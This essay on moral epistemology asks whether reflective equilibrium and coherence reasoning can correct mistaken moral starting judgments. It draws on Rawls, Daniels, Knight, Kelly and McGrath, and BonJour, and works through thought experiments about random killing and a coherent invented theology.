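# Whether Reflective Equilibrium and Coherence Reasoning Can Correct Flawed Moral Starting Points

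## What reflective equilibrium is and how it revises moral beliefs

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's moral judgments and principles agree after the person has revised each in light of the other. The term also refers to the method of seeking that state. John Rawls coined it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), and the method is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Writers often use the method without naming it, as when they propose a moral principle, test it on an example, dislike the result, and then either revise the principle or decide that their first reaction to the example was wrong.

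Anyone who uses reflective equilibrium starts from judgments they already hold, some of which may be mistaken. The method may correct these mistakes or only make them consistent with one another, depending on what it allows a person to change and on what grounds.

### Goodman on rules and inferences

The idea is older than its name and comes from logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a 1953 lecture, the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. He began with deduction. We justify a particular deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, but the rules also need justification. Goodman rejected two familiar answers, that the rules follow from a self-evident axiom and that they belong to the nature of the human mind. He thought that a rule is valid when it matches the particular inferences people actually make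 and accept. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he called the circle virtuous and wrote that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either."

The same lecture contains a small example of the method. Two rules about evidence look harmless: a statement confirms any hypothesis that implies it, and whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything the hypothesis implies. If A and B are unrelated statements, the combined claim "A and B" implies A, so A confirms "A and B" by the first rule. But "A and B" also implies B, so A confirms B by the second rule. It follows that every statement confirms every other, which nobody accepts, so at least one rule has to go, but the contradiction doesn't determine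 which. Goodman noted that Carl Hempel gave up the first rule and Rudolf Carnap gave up both.

Critics objected that people accept many bad inferences. Many gamblers, for example, think black is due after a run of red. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, replies that Goodman never meant to systematize whatever people happen to infer, since on his account practice can and should change to fit the rules. It adds that a more generous version of the account would also include the standards logicians have developed for good inference. The same objection and reply arise in ethics.

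### The steps of the method

Rawls applied the idea to morality in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he compared ethics to the study of inductive logic. He first chose whose judgments to use, and then which of their judgments. The judges should have normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, be willing to reconsider their views, and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls did not define competent judges by the principles they accept, because he wanted to test principles against their judgments.

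He then set seven conditions on the judgments. The judge must face no penalty for the verdict and gain nothing from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard the parties. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. The judge must not have reached the verdict by deliberately applying a moral principle, since such a verdict could not test that principle.

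By 1971, Rawls had loosened his conditions for a considered judgment, and the method routinely used hypothetical cases, which his 1951 paper had excluded. The person making the judgment must be calm and confident, have the relevant information, and have no personal stake in the answer. These conditions don't concern what the judgment is about, so a person can meet all of them and still be badly wrong.

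Requiring confidence in initial judgments may even do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who feels some faint pull towards equality and liberty. If that person discards every hesitant judgment at the start, they will lose the ones that might have led to better views. Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), drops the requirement for a related reason. Suppose one principle matches ten judgments that someone holds weakly, and a rival matches a single judgment that they hold with complete confidence. Knight argues that it would be odd to give the ten no weight before reflection has begun. That seems right, at least for anyone who hopes that reflection will correct errors.

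The second step is to propose principles. Someone who carefully applied a good principle would reach the same judgments and also get answers in cases where they had been unsure. The third step is to look for conflicts, usually by trying the principle on new cases.

The person then has to decide which side to change, and there is no formula for this. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person keeps whatever seems more likely to be true after due consideration. Rawls gave an example in 1951. People often blame someone for a character trait which that person could not have changed even by choosing to. When shown that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such traits, many keep the rule and decide that the blame was a mistake. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain the discarded judgment as well, for instance by a false belief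 about the facts or a narrow bias. In the later book he called our firmest convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, "provisional fixed points". A theory of justice has to fit them for now, but they too are open to revision.

### One example, narrow and wide

How much a person can revise depends on how much they take into account. Anna, for example, thinks we owe a great deal to a child drowning in front of us and nothing to a child dying far away, a comparison the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. She works through four cases, in each of which helping would cost her the price of a pair of shoes. She also tries three principles: help people near you; help in emergencies you come upon yourself; help anyone you can save at small cost.

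| Case | Anna's first judgment | Near you | Come upon yourself | Anyone, at small cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A child is drowning in a pond beside her path | Must help | Must help | Must help | Must help |
| The same pond, with ten other adults standing idle | Must help | Must help | Must help | Must help |
| She happens to see a child drowning on a live camera abroad, and a paid button releases a float | Must help | No duty | Must help | Must help |
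| A child abroad has a disease that her donation would cure | No duty | No duty | No duty | Must help |

The last judgment might not pass Rawls's filter, because Anna saves money if it is true. She can avoid this problem by asking what a stranger with the same income ought to do. Suppose she still answers that the stranger has no duty.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to their initial judgments and makes only small changes to those judgments. Anna finds that the first principle fails in the camera case. She replaces it with the second, which matches her judgments in all four cases, so she can stop. If the camera case had struck her as too strange to trust, she might have given up that judgment and kept the first principle. Either way, her view of the distant child stays the same, and a principle now supports it.

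Narrow reflection can still produce surprises. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes people who think that rationing medical care by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. When they compare the two, they notice that everyone ages while nobody changes race, so a rule that treats ages differently over a whole lifetime need not leave some people worse off than others. Some of them come to accept rationing by age under certain conditions. They change their minds because of a difference between cases they had already been thinking about. Anna has no such prompt, because her second principle leaves no conflict among her beliefs.

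In wide reflective equilibrium, a person brings judgments and principles into agreement after considering rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories, with every judgment open to revision. Background theories are theories about something other than the moral question, such as psychology, history or the nature of persons, that bear on which principles to accept. Anna now has to take the third principle seriously even though it contradicts one of her judgments, and ask why coming upon an emergency should matter so much. The fact that many other people could donate doesn't seem to explain it, because she thought it made no difference that ten other adults could have waded into the pond. It may matter because donations rarely reach the child, a factual claim that evidence about charities can settle.

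Suppose next that she learns from psychologists that sympathy depends heavily on seeing and hearing the victim, and fades with distance even when help would work equally well. This would explain why she holds her fourth judgment whether or not the judgment is true, so she would have a reason to trust it less and might give it up. Another background theory could support the judgment. If the main role of morality is to let people who deal with one another rely on one another, special duties towards those we meet make sense, and Anna might keep her view on better grounds than before. She might also conclude that she owes distant children something, though less. Considering background theories can therefore challenge the judgment, but it does not determine whether she keeps it. Rawls wrote only that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift", and he allowed that the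 starting judgments, or the course of reflection itself, might affect which view a person finally reaches.

The versions therefore differ in how large a change they permit and what can prompt it. In the narrow version, Anna has reason to revise her views only when her own judgments and principles conflict. In the wide version, a rival theory, a new argument, or a discovery about where a judgment came from can also prompt revision, even when her views already fit together. The philosopher Michael DePaul's "radical" reading, which Knight defends, adds experiences to this list. On this reading, a film about lives very unlike one's own may properly change a moral view, because it can offset the limits of one's upbringing.

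According to Mikhail's *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (2011), Rawls drew the distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium in 1971 and first used those terms in his 1974 lecture *The Independence of Moral Theory*. The standard definitions come from a 1979 paper by Norman Daniels, which he reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996). For Daniels, a narrow equilibrium consists of (a) a set of considered judgments and (b) a set of principles that systematizes them. A wide equilibrium adds (c) the relevant background theories, with all three adjusted to one another. Mikhail complains that Daniels changed the subject without saying so, since Rawls took both kinds of equilibrium to be states reached in studying human moral psychology and Daniels did not. The difference matters for correction because a person's moral sense could be described accurately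 and still be faulty.

### The independence constraint

Background theories help only if they add something new. Suppose Anna defends her second principle with the theory that morality exists to govern dealings between people who meet, and her only reason for believing the theory is her conviction that she owes distant children nothing. She has then counted one judgment twice. Daniels ruled this out with the independence constraint, under which background theories must not rest on the same judgments they are supposed to support. They must make a principle more acceptable than its rivals on grounds at least partly separate from its fit with those judgments. Otherwise, he argued, the wide equilibrium offers no more support than the narrow one.

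Circular reasoning is harder to spot in a longer argument. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. This person argues that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, adds that nobody chooses freely, and concludes that justice forbids leaving anyone very badly off. If the person's only ground for denying free choice is the original conviction, the argument gives that conviction no additional support, even though it seems to draw on independent theories of fairness and free will.

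Philosophers disagree about how much the constraint accomplishes. D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy it by holding some moral judgments back at first and bringing them in later to support a background theory. Knight answers that the constraint forbids using a judgment in both roles and does not permit anyone to hold one back. DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary, since a person who invents background beliefs to suit their moral judgments is already not following the method. That is true of deliberate cheating, but the more likely problem is a person who does not notice that their background beliefs depend on their moral judgments.

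The constraint is nearly indispensable for correcting errors. Measurements of how sympathy varies with distance can count against Anna's judgment about the distant child, but a theory she built from that judgment never can. The constraint is also weaker than it looks, because it only prohibits using the same judgments twice. Two separate sets of judgments can still come from the same upbringing and share its mistakes.

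### What the starting judgments contribute

An old problem about justification underlies these disputes. If one belief needs support from a second, and the second from a third, the chain goes on forever, stops somewhere or loops back. Foundationalists hold that it stops at beliefs that have some justification independent of other beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another rather than by resting on foundations.

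Most philosophers have read reflective equilibrium as coherentist, and Rawls encouraged that reading. He wrote that the justification of a conception of justice lies in "the mutual support of many considerations", and he did not appeal to self-evident premises. In the wide version, a background theory can also overturn a judgment, which fits badly with the traditional view that justification rests on fixed foundations.

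The other reading also has support. Knight imagines two complete packages of judgments, principles and theories that contradict each other but are equally coherent internally. A person who has thought everything through accepts one of them. Coherence cannot explain this choice, so the person must accept that package because they believe its judgments and not those in the other. Knight concludes that the method mixes the two approaches, with a person's actual judgments acting as fallible foundations and coherence adding further support. This seems the most accurate description of what people do when they use the method, and it leaves two places where they can go wrong.

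The garbage-in objection is that a method that starts from unreliable judgments produces unreliable conclusions, however well a person follows it. Richard Brandt pressed this objection by demanding that judgments have initial credibility, meaning support they have before anyone considers how well they fit with other beliefs.

The isolation objection is that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent yet have no contact with the facts it is about. Laurence BonJour, who once defended coherentism, tried to answer this objection by arguing that coherence is connected with truth.

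Both objections are most serious for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or would believe on reflection. Rawls set that issue aside and called the search for reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology". Knight's modest answer to the realist is that the method can justify beliefs, but any belief it justifies may still be false.

### Scattered and systematic error

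The damage that bad starting judgments do depends on whether their errors are scattered or systematic. Scattered errors differ from one judgment to the next and have no common cause. For example, a person may be too harsh one day because of a headache and too lenient another day because the offender resembles a friend. Systematic errors share a cause, so they skew many judgments in the same direction.

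In 1951, Rawls relied on errors being scattered when he wrote that individual predilections tend to cancel out once the principles cover the judgments of many people on many cases. Suppose each of eleven people judges a case correctly with probability 0.7. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. If a single cause makes them all err together, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, no more often than one person alone.

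Much the same is true of principles. Scattered mistakes show up as exceptions to a principle that fits a person's other judgments, which gives the person a reason to reconsider them. A principle can fit systematic mistakes, however, because they form a pattern. If Anna is wrong about the distant child, she is probably wrong in the same direction about distant famines and floods, and her second principle covers all of them. Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree does not help here, because it lets through any mistake they all share.

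Artificial intelligence makes this question more important. A language model learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing, so it takes its moral starting points from that writing, including errors that most of the writers shared. It may also be far better than people at searching for principles and contradictions. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach the ideal form of wide reflective equilibrium, partly because nobody can examine every possible principle and every argument for it, but a machine could examine many more than a person can. DePaul remarked that in a conservative version of the method, where the strength of a person's initial commitments settles every revision, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest once the person had supplied the starting judgments. If coherence can correct systematic error, such a machine might arrive at better moral views than the people it learned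 from, but if coherence removes only scattered error, the machine would just find tidier principles for their shared mistakes.

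## A person who believes that random killing is required

The garbage-in objection is easiest to test on a plainly bad starting judgment. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath proposed one in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010): "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly." Suppose Martin believes this. He is calm, well informed and free of doubt, and he gains nothing if it is true. He accepts that he could be one of the people who die, so he isn't making an exception for himself. His belief therefore passes Rawls's test for a considered judgment.

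### The argument from the case

The objection behind the example goes back to Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt distinguished how firmly a person believes something from how credible it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that nobody had given a reason to think that firmly held moral beliefs are more credible. Without such a reason, making moral beliefs coherent would be like removing the contradictions from a novel, which doesn't make its events more likely to have happened. He therefore demanded initial credibility, which firm belief alone does not provide.

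Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrate the worry with a computer program that translates English claims into logical notation and sorts them into a consistent set. If a determined racist entered his opinions, the program would return a more consistent set of racist opinions.

Kelly and McGrath turned the complaint into an argument, which Knight discusses in a 2017 chapter on the method. Applied to Martin, it has six steps:

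1. A method is defective if someone could follow it perfectly and end up with unreasonable views.
2. A person follows reflective equilibrium perfectly by starting from all of their considered judgments, and no others, and reaching wide equilibrium without a mistake on the way.
3. Martin's belief can be a considered judgment.
4. It can survive the adjustments, if Martin changes whatever conflicts with it.
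5. It is an unreasonable belief.
6. So the method is defective.

Kelly and McGrath don't expect any method to guarantee truth. A careful detective can follow every clue correctly and still arrest the wrong person, but the detective's belief was at least reasonable. They argue that the best method should not permit unreasonable beliefs, and they think science meets this standard. Suppose someone starts with baseless opinions about fruit flies and then studies the flies by the best scientific methods. We would expect the research to eliminate those opinions. Any that survived would no longer be unreasonable, presumably because they had passed tests that could have refuted them. Martin's belief gains nothing comparable by surviving reflection, since he may have kept it only by giving up whatever conflicted with it. Kelly and McGrath raise similar doubts about a coherent theology and about the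 starting probabilities in Bayesian reasoning.

The obvious remedy is to admit only judgments that already have something in their favour. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) explain in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* that Kelly and McGrath recommend this remedy, but think it means the method can no longer claim to be the whole account of moral justification. Something else would have to show which judgments deserve admission, and the search for equilibrium would begin only after the most interesting work was done.

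T. M. Scanlon, who has called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method", concedes a good deal of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person can be well informed and search conscientiously, yet still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. The method's force depends partly on the judgments a person starts from. When someone else reaches a different equilibrium, Scanlon advises us to find where our reasoning diverged and ask who decided better at that point. Martin's reasoning diverges from ours at the start, so Scanlon can call him unjustified without giving up the method. But that verdict relies on our own judgment that random killing is wrong, and Martin could follow the same steps and conclude that the mistake was ours.

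### Whether wide reflection would remove the belief

Most defenders of the method deny that the belief would survive. Knight argues that Kelly and McGrath treat a person's final principles as a direct expression of the judgments that person began with. That may be roughly true of narrow reflective equilibrium, but in the wide version a rival principle, an argument or a background theory could lead Martin to give up his belief. Rechnitzer and Schmidt add that he needs principles that cover many cases and show how the cases are related, not just a list of convictions that don't contradict each other. He also has to consider the views of people he regards as his equals or as experts. Arguments against random killing from human rights or the Golden Rule are easy to find, while it is hard to think of even one argument for it whose premises all have some appeal.

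Critics may answer that the arguments would then be correcting Martin, and that reflective equilibrium is just a name for considering them. Joseph Raz similarly objected that the wide method takes us back to ordinary philosophical argument. Scanlon calls the charge "largely correct" but is not much troubled by it. In Martin's case, the name matters less than whether the arguments would persuade him, which depends on what else he believes.

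Ellis and McBrayer suggest a rule for settling conflicts between judgments. Each judgment gets a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it seems true, and the person makes whichever revision gives up less. Suppose Martin holds his belief about killing at 0.9 and four other judgments at 0.7 each: that causing needless suffering is wrong, that strangers' lives matter, that nobody should die for something they didn't do, and that people should be able to walk down a street in safety. If the strengths are added, he gives up 2.8 by keeping the belief and 0.9 by dropping it, so he should drop it even though it is the judgment he is surest of.

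Martin could, however, keep all five judgments by adding an exception to his principles, so that killing is wrong except when morality demands a random victim. This would make his principles less simple. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that ad hoc repairs like this usually lower the credibility of the whole position. They probably do, but how much they lower it for Martin depends on how much he cares about simplicity. On Ellis and McBrayer's account, the reason to prefer one way of sorting beliefs over another is that it seems more likely to lead to the truth, so that preference also depends on how things seem to him.

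Rechnitzer and Schmidt are too optimistic when they also claim that his other commitments would outweigh the belief however strongly he held it. Their claim holds if strengths are added and cannot exceed 1, but confidence can also be measured in odds, which multiply and have no maximum. Five independent judgments held at ten to one each combine to odds of a hundred thousand to one, so a belief held at a million to one still outweighs them. The strength of an unshakable conviction may well work more like odds.

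The outcome reverses if other judgments support the bad one. Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, describes someone who judges in one crowded place after another that they must kill a few random people there. This person then adopts a principle that fits all these judgments, that one must kill a few random people in any crowd. Suppose Clara, like this person, holds at 0.7 each that random killing was a duty in a particular market, station, stadium, theatre and square. She also shares Martin's belief at 0.9 and his four sound judgments at 0.7 each. The views that favor killing now total 4.4, and the judgments that oppose them total 2.8. Under the rule that corrected Martin, Clara should therefore stop believing that strangers' lives matter.

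Clara's case also answers another of Knight's replies. He points out that the method doesn't *lead* Martin to his belief, since Martin held it from the start, and says that any complaint should be about the life history that produced it. This is fair as a point about blame, but a method meant to correct flawed beliefs can still be faulted for leaving them in place. In Clara's case the method does lead to new unreasonable beliefs, because her principle requires killings in crowds she previously had no opinion about. Before she reflected, her sound judgments might have made her hesitate.

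Wide reflection could still correct her view. A psychological theory about why crowds affect her this way might undermine all six judgments at once, but only if she accepted the theory. She must also consider other people's views, but only those of people she regards as equals or experts. If she grew up among people who think as she does, consulting them would strengthen her mistaken judgments.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit that their confidence rests on an empirical assumption about people's moral commitments. The assumption is safe for random killing, since almost everyone holds many judgments that oppose it. Daniels made a similar point about the judgment that inflicting gratuitous pain is wrong. He wrote that this judgment is open to revision like any other, but that to imagine giving it up we might have to imagine people quite unlike those we know. The assumption is much less safe for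 a mistake that most of a society shares, because the judgments that would oppose it may be few or weak.

If the belief did survive, Rechnitzer and Schmidt would accept that it was reasonable for Martin to hold it, and that other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on that. They note that a principle can look absurd and still be right, as with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. But physicists accept the uncertainty principle as part of a theory that predicts what their instruments record, and Martin has no such evidence. Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer the charge that the method licenses unreasonable belief only by calling Martin's belief reasonable, and the method would still have failed to correct it.

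### Whether science has the same problem

Knight doubts that the comparison with fruit flies favours science. Kelly and McGrath leave the baseless opinions vague, so he imagines a researcher who believes that God created fruit flies by specific acts within the last 10,000 years, that scripture literally describes these acts, and that religion requires people to disregard any evidence to the contrary. Knight thinks this researcher could follow the best scientific procedures and still hold unreasonable views. He concludes that neither science nor reflective equilibrium is guaranteed to correct such views, but that both do better than the alternatives because they expose people to the best evidence in their fields.

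The creationist is a poor match for Martin. A researcher who disregards contrary evidence is not following the best scientific procedures, whereas Martin may consider every argument fairly. If the creationist looks at the evidence, the results can count against his view, because the flies breed and mutate in the same way whatever he believes. When Martin reflects, he mostly gets more of his own judgments. Knight notes earlier in the chapter that a scientist may not reject a confident empirical judgment because it conflicts with a hypothesis he favours, but a political theorist may reject a confident moral judgment because it conflicts with an attractive principle. Clara did this when she gave up her sound judgments.

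Ellis and McBrayer deny that contact with the world matters here. They argue that scientists living in a simulated world would also have justified beliefs, since observations support a theory only by making it seem true. Perhaps the scientists' beliefs would be justified, but they would be badly wrong about where they were. The example shows at most that people can have justified beliefs without such contact, and it gives no reason to think they could discover their mistakes without it.

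### Whether seeming true is enough

Ellis and McBrayer's own answer to the garbage-in objection is phenomenal conservatism. On this view, if something seems true to a person, they have some reason to believe it until they find a reason to doubt it. Someone who remembers parking the car in the garage may believe it is there. Likewise, people should begin moral reflection with all the judgments that seem true to them, and only those.

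This shows that the starting point isn't arbitrary, and it replies directly to Brandt, because seeming true would itself provide initial credibility. But it seems true to Martin that he must sometimes kill at random, so that belief also has initial credibility, and more than his belief that needless suffering is wrong. Ellis and McBrayer grant that a person may still put in garbage, "albeit garbage that seems okay to you", but reply that a demand for further support would never end, since every method has to stop somewhere. They are probably right, and Brandt may have been asking for something that no field can fully supply. It doesn't follow that moral judgments are as reliable as memories of where one parked, which a person can check by walking to the garage.

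Edward tries to exclude such principles by appealing to the conditions for using reflective equilibrium. People who use the method presumably think that one ought to use it, and Rawls suggests that they set aside judgments made while upset or frightened. A principle that kept everyone in terror would leave few occasions for using the method, so it fits badly with the belief that one ought to use it. This argument counts against Clara's principle, at least if many people obeyed it. It has little force against Martin, who thinks that such killings should be occasional, and none against killings that nobody hears about. Edward wonders in a footnote whether the method could still allow evil principles that applied only in highly peculiar contexts. It seems clear that it could, and that it could also allow any principle whose victims suffer without the knowledge of the people using the method.

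### Whether to filter the starting judgments

If nothing in the process reliably removes Martin's belief, one option is to exclude it from the start. Knight accepts limits on the circumstances in which people judge, because a person who is drunk when judging will also be drunk when reflecting, and reflection can't repair that. He rejects limits on the content of their judgments, because he thinks wide reflection tests content more thoroughly than any initial screening.

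Rechnitzer and Schmidt reject even Rawls's filter. They share the worry about discarding hesitant judgments, such as an early doubt that homosexuality was a sin, and add that strong emotion can alert people to an injustice they overlook when calm. They would let people weigh hesitation, emotion and self-interest during reflection, but leave open whether a filter is a useful shortcut when time is short.

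Kelly and McGrath also object to Rawls's filter. A person of colour has an obvious interest in the judgment that people of colour deserve equal consideration, so the rule against personal stakes seems to exclude it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt find this reading uncharitable, since the person could ask whether they would make the same judgment if it did not affect them. But if Kelly and McGrath read the rule correctly, it excludes a plainly sound judgment and admits Martin's.

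Kelly and McGrath want a filter that selects for rational support instead of calm or confidence. But many sound moral judgments can't be supported in the way this requires. Knight is firmly convinced that no fellow citizen should starve when it is avoidable, but he finds it hard to name any evidence for this. He can say that a starving person suffers and eventually dies, but these facts support his judgment only for someone who already thinks that suffering and death matter. A filter that required independent evidence would exclude both this judgment and Martin's, while one that required only consistency and correct facts could admit both. To admit one and exclude the other, the filter's designer would already need the moral knowledge that the filter was meant to secure.

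Advocates of a filter could try to avoid this by explaining what makes some moral judgments reliable. Daniels admitted that it would be good to have satisfactory credentials for considered judgments, but Cloos (2009) complains in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments* that Daniels did not supply them. Cloos proposes three filters based on ethical intuitionism, the view that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. But Martin didn't infer his belief from anything either, so an intuitionist has to explain what distinguishes Martin's conviction from moral knowledge without just pointing to what Martin believes.

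Facts about what caused a moral belief can sometimes count against it. If Martin's belief began with a head injury that also damaged his memory and his grasp of ordinary facts, he would have a reason to distrust it that did not depend on any view about killing. Such evidence is not always available, and a judgment with no known defect in its history may still be wrong.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt add that any filter must itself be justified through reflective equilibrium. Martin would test each proposed filter against his other beliefs, and he would have a strong reason to reject one that excluded the judgment he was surest of. So other people would have to choose the filters most likely to correct him.

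## A coherent theology that nothing outside it can test

Critics sometimes compare reflective equilibrium in ethics with astrology. An astrologer could bring judgments about horoscopes into equilibrium with astrological principles, but hardly anyone thinks this would support astrology. So it is fair to ask why the same procedure should support a moral theory.

Scanlon answers that astrology makes claims about what happens on earth and why, and that the sciences give us good reason to reject those claims. The wide method requires the astrologer to consider the sciences, so the comparison is a problem only for the narrow method. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson imagines an astrologer who dismisses evidence from astrophysics and psychology by claiming that only astrology can determine whether astrology succeeds. McPherson finds this absurd and calls astrology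 a "hopeless discipline", meaning that its characteristic methods can't achieve its goals. He thinks the most dramatic challenges to ethics suggest that ethics is hopeless in the same way.

Kelly and McGrath describe a harder case, which Scanlon's answer doesn't cover. Their believer has a bizarre theology that is perfectly coherent and makes no claim that observation could contradict. For example, suppose Tobias believes that nine gods made the world and then withdrew forever. The gods ranked people by season of birth, so anyone born in winter owes obedience to anyone born in summer. They answer no prayers, leave no traces, and reward or punish people only after death. No finding in physics or biology conflicts with these beliefs.

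A demand for evidence would rule out Tobias's views, but it would also rule out sound moral judgments, as it did in Martin's case. Moral philosophers therefore need an objection to Tobias that doesn't apply equally to them.

### Equally coherent systems

The theology illustrates the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs. If a person's beliefs could be coherent whatever the world was like, their coherence is no evidence of what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* pairs this with the alternative systems objection: for any coherent system, there could be others that are equally coherent and contradict it. They can't all be true, and coherence alone can't show which one is.

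Tobias's beliefs do well on the usual tests of coherence. BonJour proposed five in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). A coherent system must be logically consistent, and it is more coherent if its beliefs don't make one another improbable, if many strong inferences connect them, if it doesn't split into unrelated parts, and if it leaves few anomalies unexplained. The theology contains no contradictions, derives duties from ranks and ranks from divine decisions, and can explain anything by the gods' wishes. Tobias could make it more coherent by inventing more doctrine, because a larger system has room for more inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of inferences by the number of beliefs, but this would only remove the advantage of size.

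If Tobias swapped "summer" and "winter" throughout his theology, every inference would still hold. The new theology would be as coherent as the old one but would reverse everyone's duties. He could also change the number of gods. If theologies with one god, two gods and so on up to a hundred are equally coherent, and nothing else favours any of them, none can be more than 1 percent likely, because at most one is true.

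Tobias accepts only one of these theologies, because he finds its claims convincing, but someone raised on the reversed version would find that one convincing instead. The problem also arises outside religion. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, report the traditional objection that false beliefs can support and explain one another in all the ways that true beliefs can.

### BonJour's observation requirement

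In his 1985 book, BonJour tried to answer the objection without giving up coherentism. He began with "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which a person doesn't infer from other beliefs and which seem to come from outside. Suppose Tobias looks out of the window and comes to believe, without inferring it, that it is raining. He can defend this belief by appealing to two other beliefs, that it came to him unprompted and that beliefs of this kind have usually turned out to be true.

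BonJour's Observation Requirement was that a justified system of empirical beliefs must contain spontaneous beliefs that are likely to be true according to the system itself. The idea behind it, quoted in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013), is that observation should in principle be able to confirm or refute any claim that reason alone can't establish. It can do so directly or through the claim's connections with other claims.

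The requirement was meant to connect coherence with truth. People can't choose their spontaneous beliefs, so someone with a badly mistaken picture of the world should keep having surprises that force them to revise it. If the picture instead stays coherent and stable for a long time, that needs an explanation. According to Hauptli's *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8* (2013), BonJour thought the best explanation was that situations cause the spontaneous beliefs that describe them, and that the whole picture roughly matches reality.

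Tobias's theology fails the requirement because nothing he could see bears on it. But suppose he also wakes each morning with new convictions about the gods and believes that such convictions are reliable. His system then meets the requirement by its own standards, even though the convictions may come only from his upbringing. Hauptli notes that in one passage BonJour claimed only that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world", while the argument for truth needs real input.

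BonJour had tried to exclude invented systems by requiring that someone actually hold and apply them. He suggested that an arbitrary system would then break down, because the spontaneous beliefs it described would not occur. BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, concedes that this reply fails. To know that the spontaneous beliefs occur, a person needs direct awareness of their own mind, but a coherentist may appeal only to how beliefs fit together. If the coherentist relies instead on the *belief* that they occur, a rival system can also include the belief that its own spontaneous beliefs occur.

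Susan Haack, whose criticism helped to persuade BonJour, had posed the problem as a dilemma in *Coherentism Discomposed*. If a system can meet the requirement merely by including the belief that some of its beliefs come from observation, the requirement is compatible with coherentism but does not guarantee contact with the world. If the beliefs must really come from observation, coherence is no longer the only source of justification. In 1999, BonJour called coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless", a remark quoted in *Coherentism*.

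He still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component, as in weak foundationalism, the mixed structure that Knight finds in reflective equilibrium. Kauppinen and Hirvelä also favour this structure, though they accept that people can wrongly believe their starting judgments are reliable enough, and then lack justification even if their beliefs are coherent. Tobias may be in that position with his morning convictions.

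Many moral philosophers remain coherentists, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes coherentism as a minority position among epistemologists that is probably widely accepted only in moral epistemology. Its acceptance there is surprising because it is especially hard to see what could provide the missing outside input in ethics.

### What could take the place of observation in ethics

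Sarah McGrath writes that people don't design crucial experiments to discover what someone ought to do, and don't think observation confirms their moral beliefs. Justin Clarke-Doane, who quotes her in *Moral Epistemology* (2012), compares ethics with mathematics, which also seems to do without observation. He finds it hard to see how anyone could reject moral realism on such grounds and remain a realist about mathematics. McPherson sees a difference, since emotion and ideology have less influence in mathematics and disagreement is less common. A mathematical proof often settles a dispute between people who began on opposite sides, but Tobias has no comparable way to settle his with a believer in the reversed theology.

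Some philosophers, including Robert Audi, think people can perceive moral facts. Suppose Tobias sees a summer-born man kick an exhausted servant and the act immediately strikes him as cruel. His reaction resembles an observation in that he didn't infer it from a principle and it may conflict with his theology. When he sees rain, the rain is part of the best explanation of his belief. But the kick, the servant's cry and his upbringing may completely explain his reaction here, whether or not the kick was wrong. A neighbour with a different upbringing might see proper discipline. If they disagreed about the width of the road, they could measure it, but here they can only consult more moral judgments.

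A realist can reply that the wrongness of the kick consists partly in the servant's pain, which helps explain the reaction. That may well be true, but Tobias could use it to defend his perception only if he already had reason to think that a servant's pain makes an act wrong, and his theology might deny that.

Emotional responses can have a larger effect. *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* (Sayre-McCord, 1996) describes moral knowledge as partly knowing how to act, react and feel. If this is right, Tobias could have a coherent set of moral propositions and still lack some of the abilities needed to apply them well. DePaul's radical version of the method also allows for moral conversion, as when a person becomes convinced by the worldview of a thinker like Marx or Nietzsche. Tobias might change in this way after nursing a winter-born servant through an illness, but he might also become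 more devout after hearing a magnificent hymn to the nine gods.

Emotion therefore produces new judgments but is a poor test of them. Kauppinen and Hirvelä cite studies in which disgust affected people's moral judgments even when it had nothing to do with what they were judging. People who know about this influence can allow for it, but those who don't will mistake their disgust for moral insight. If Tobias feels pity that his theology can't accommodate, he learns that something has to change, but he still has to decide whether to trust the pity or the theology.

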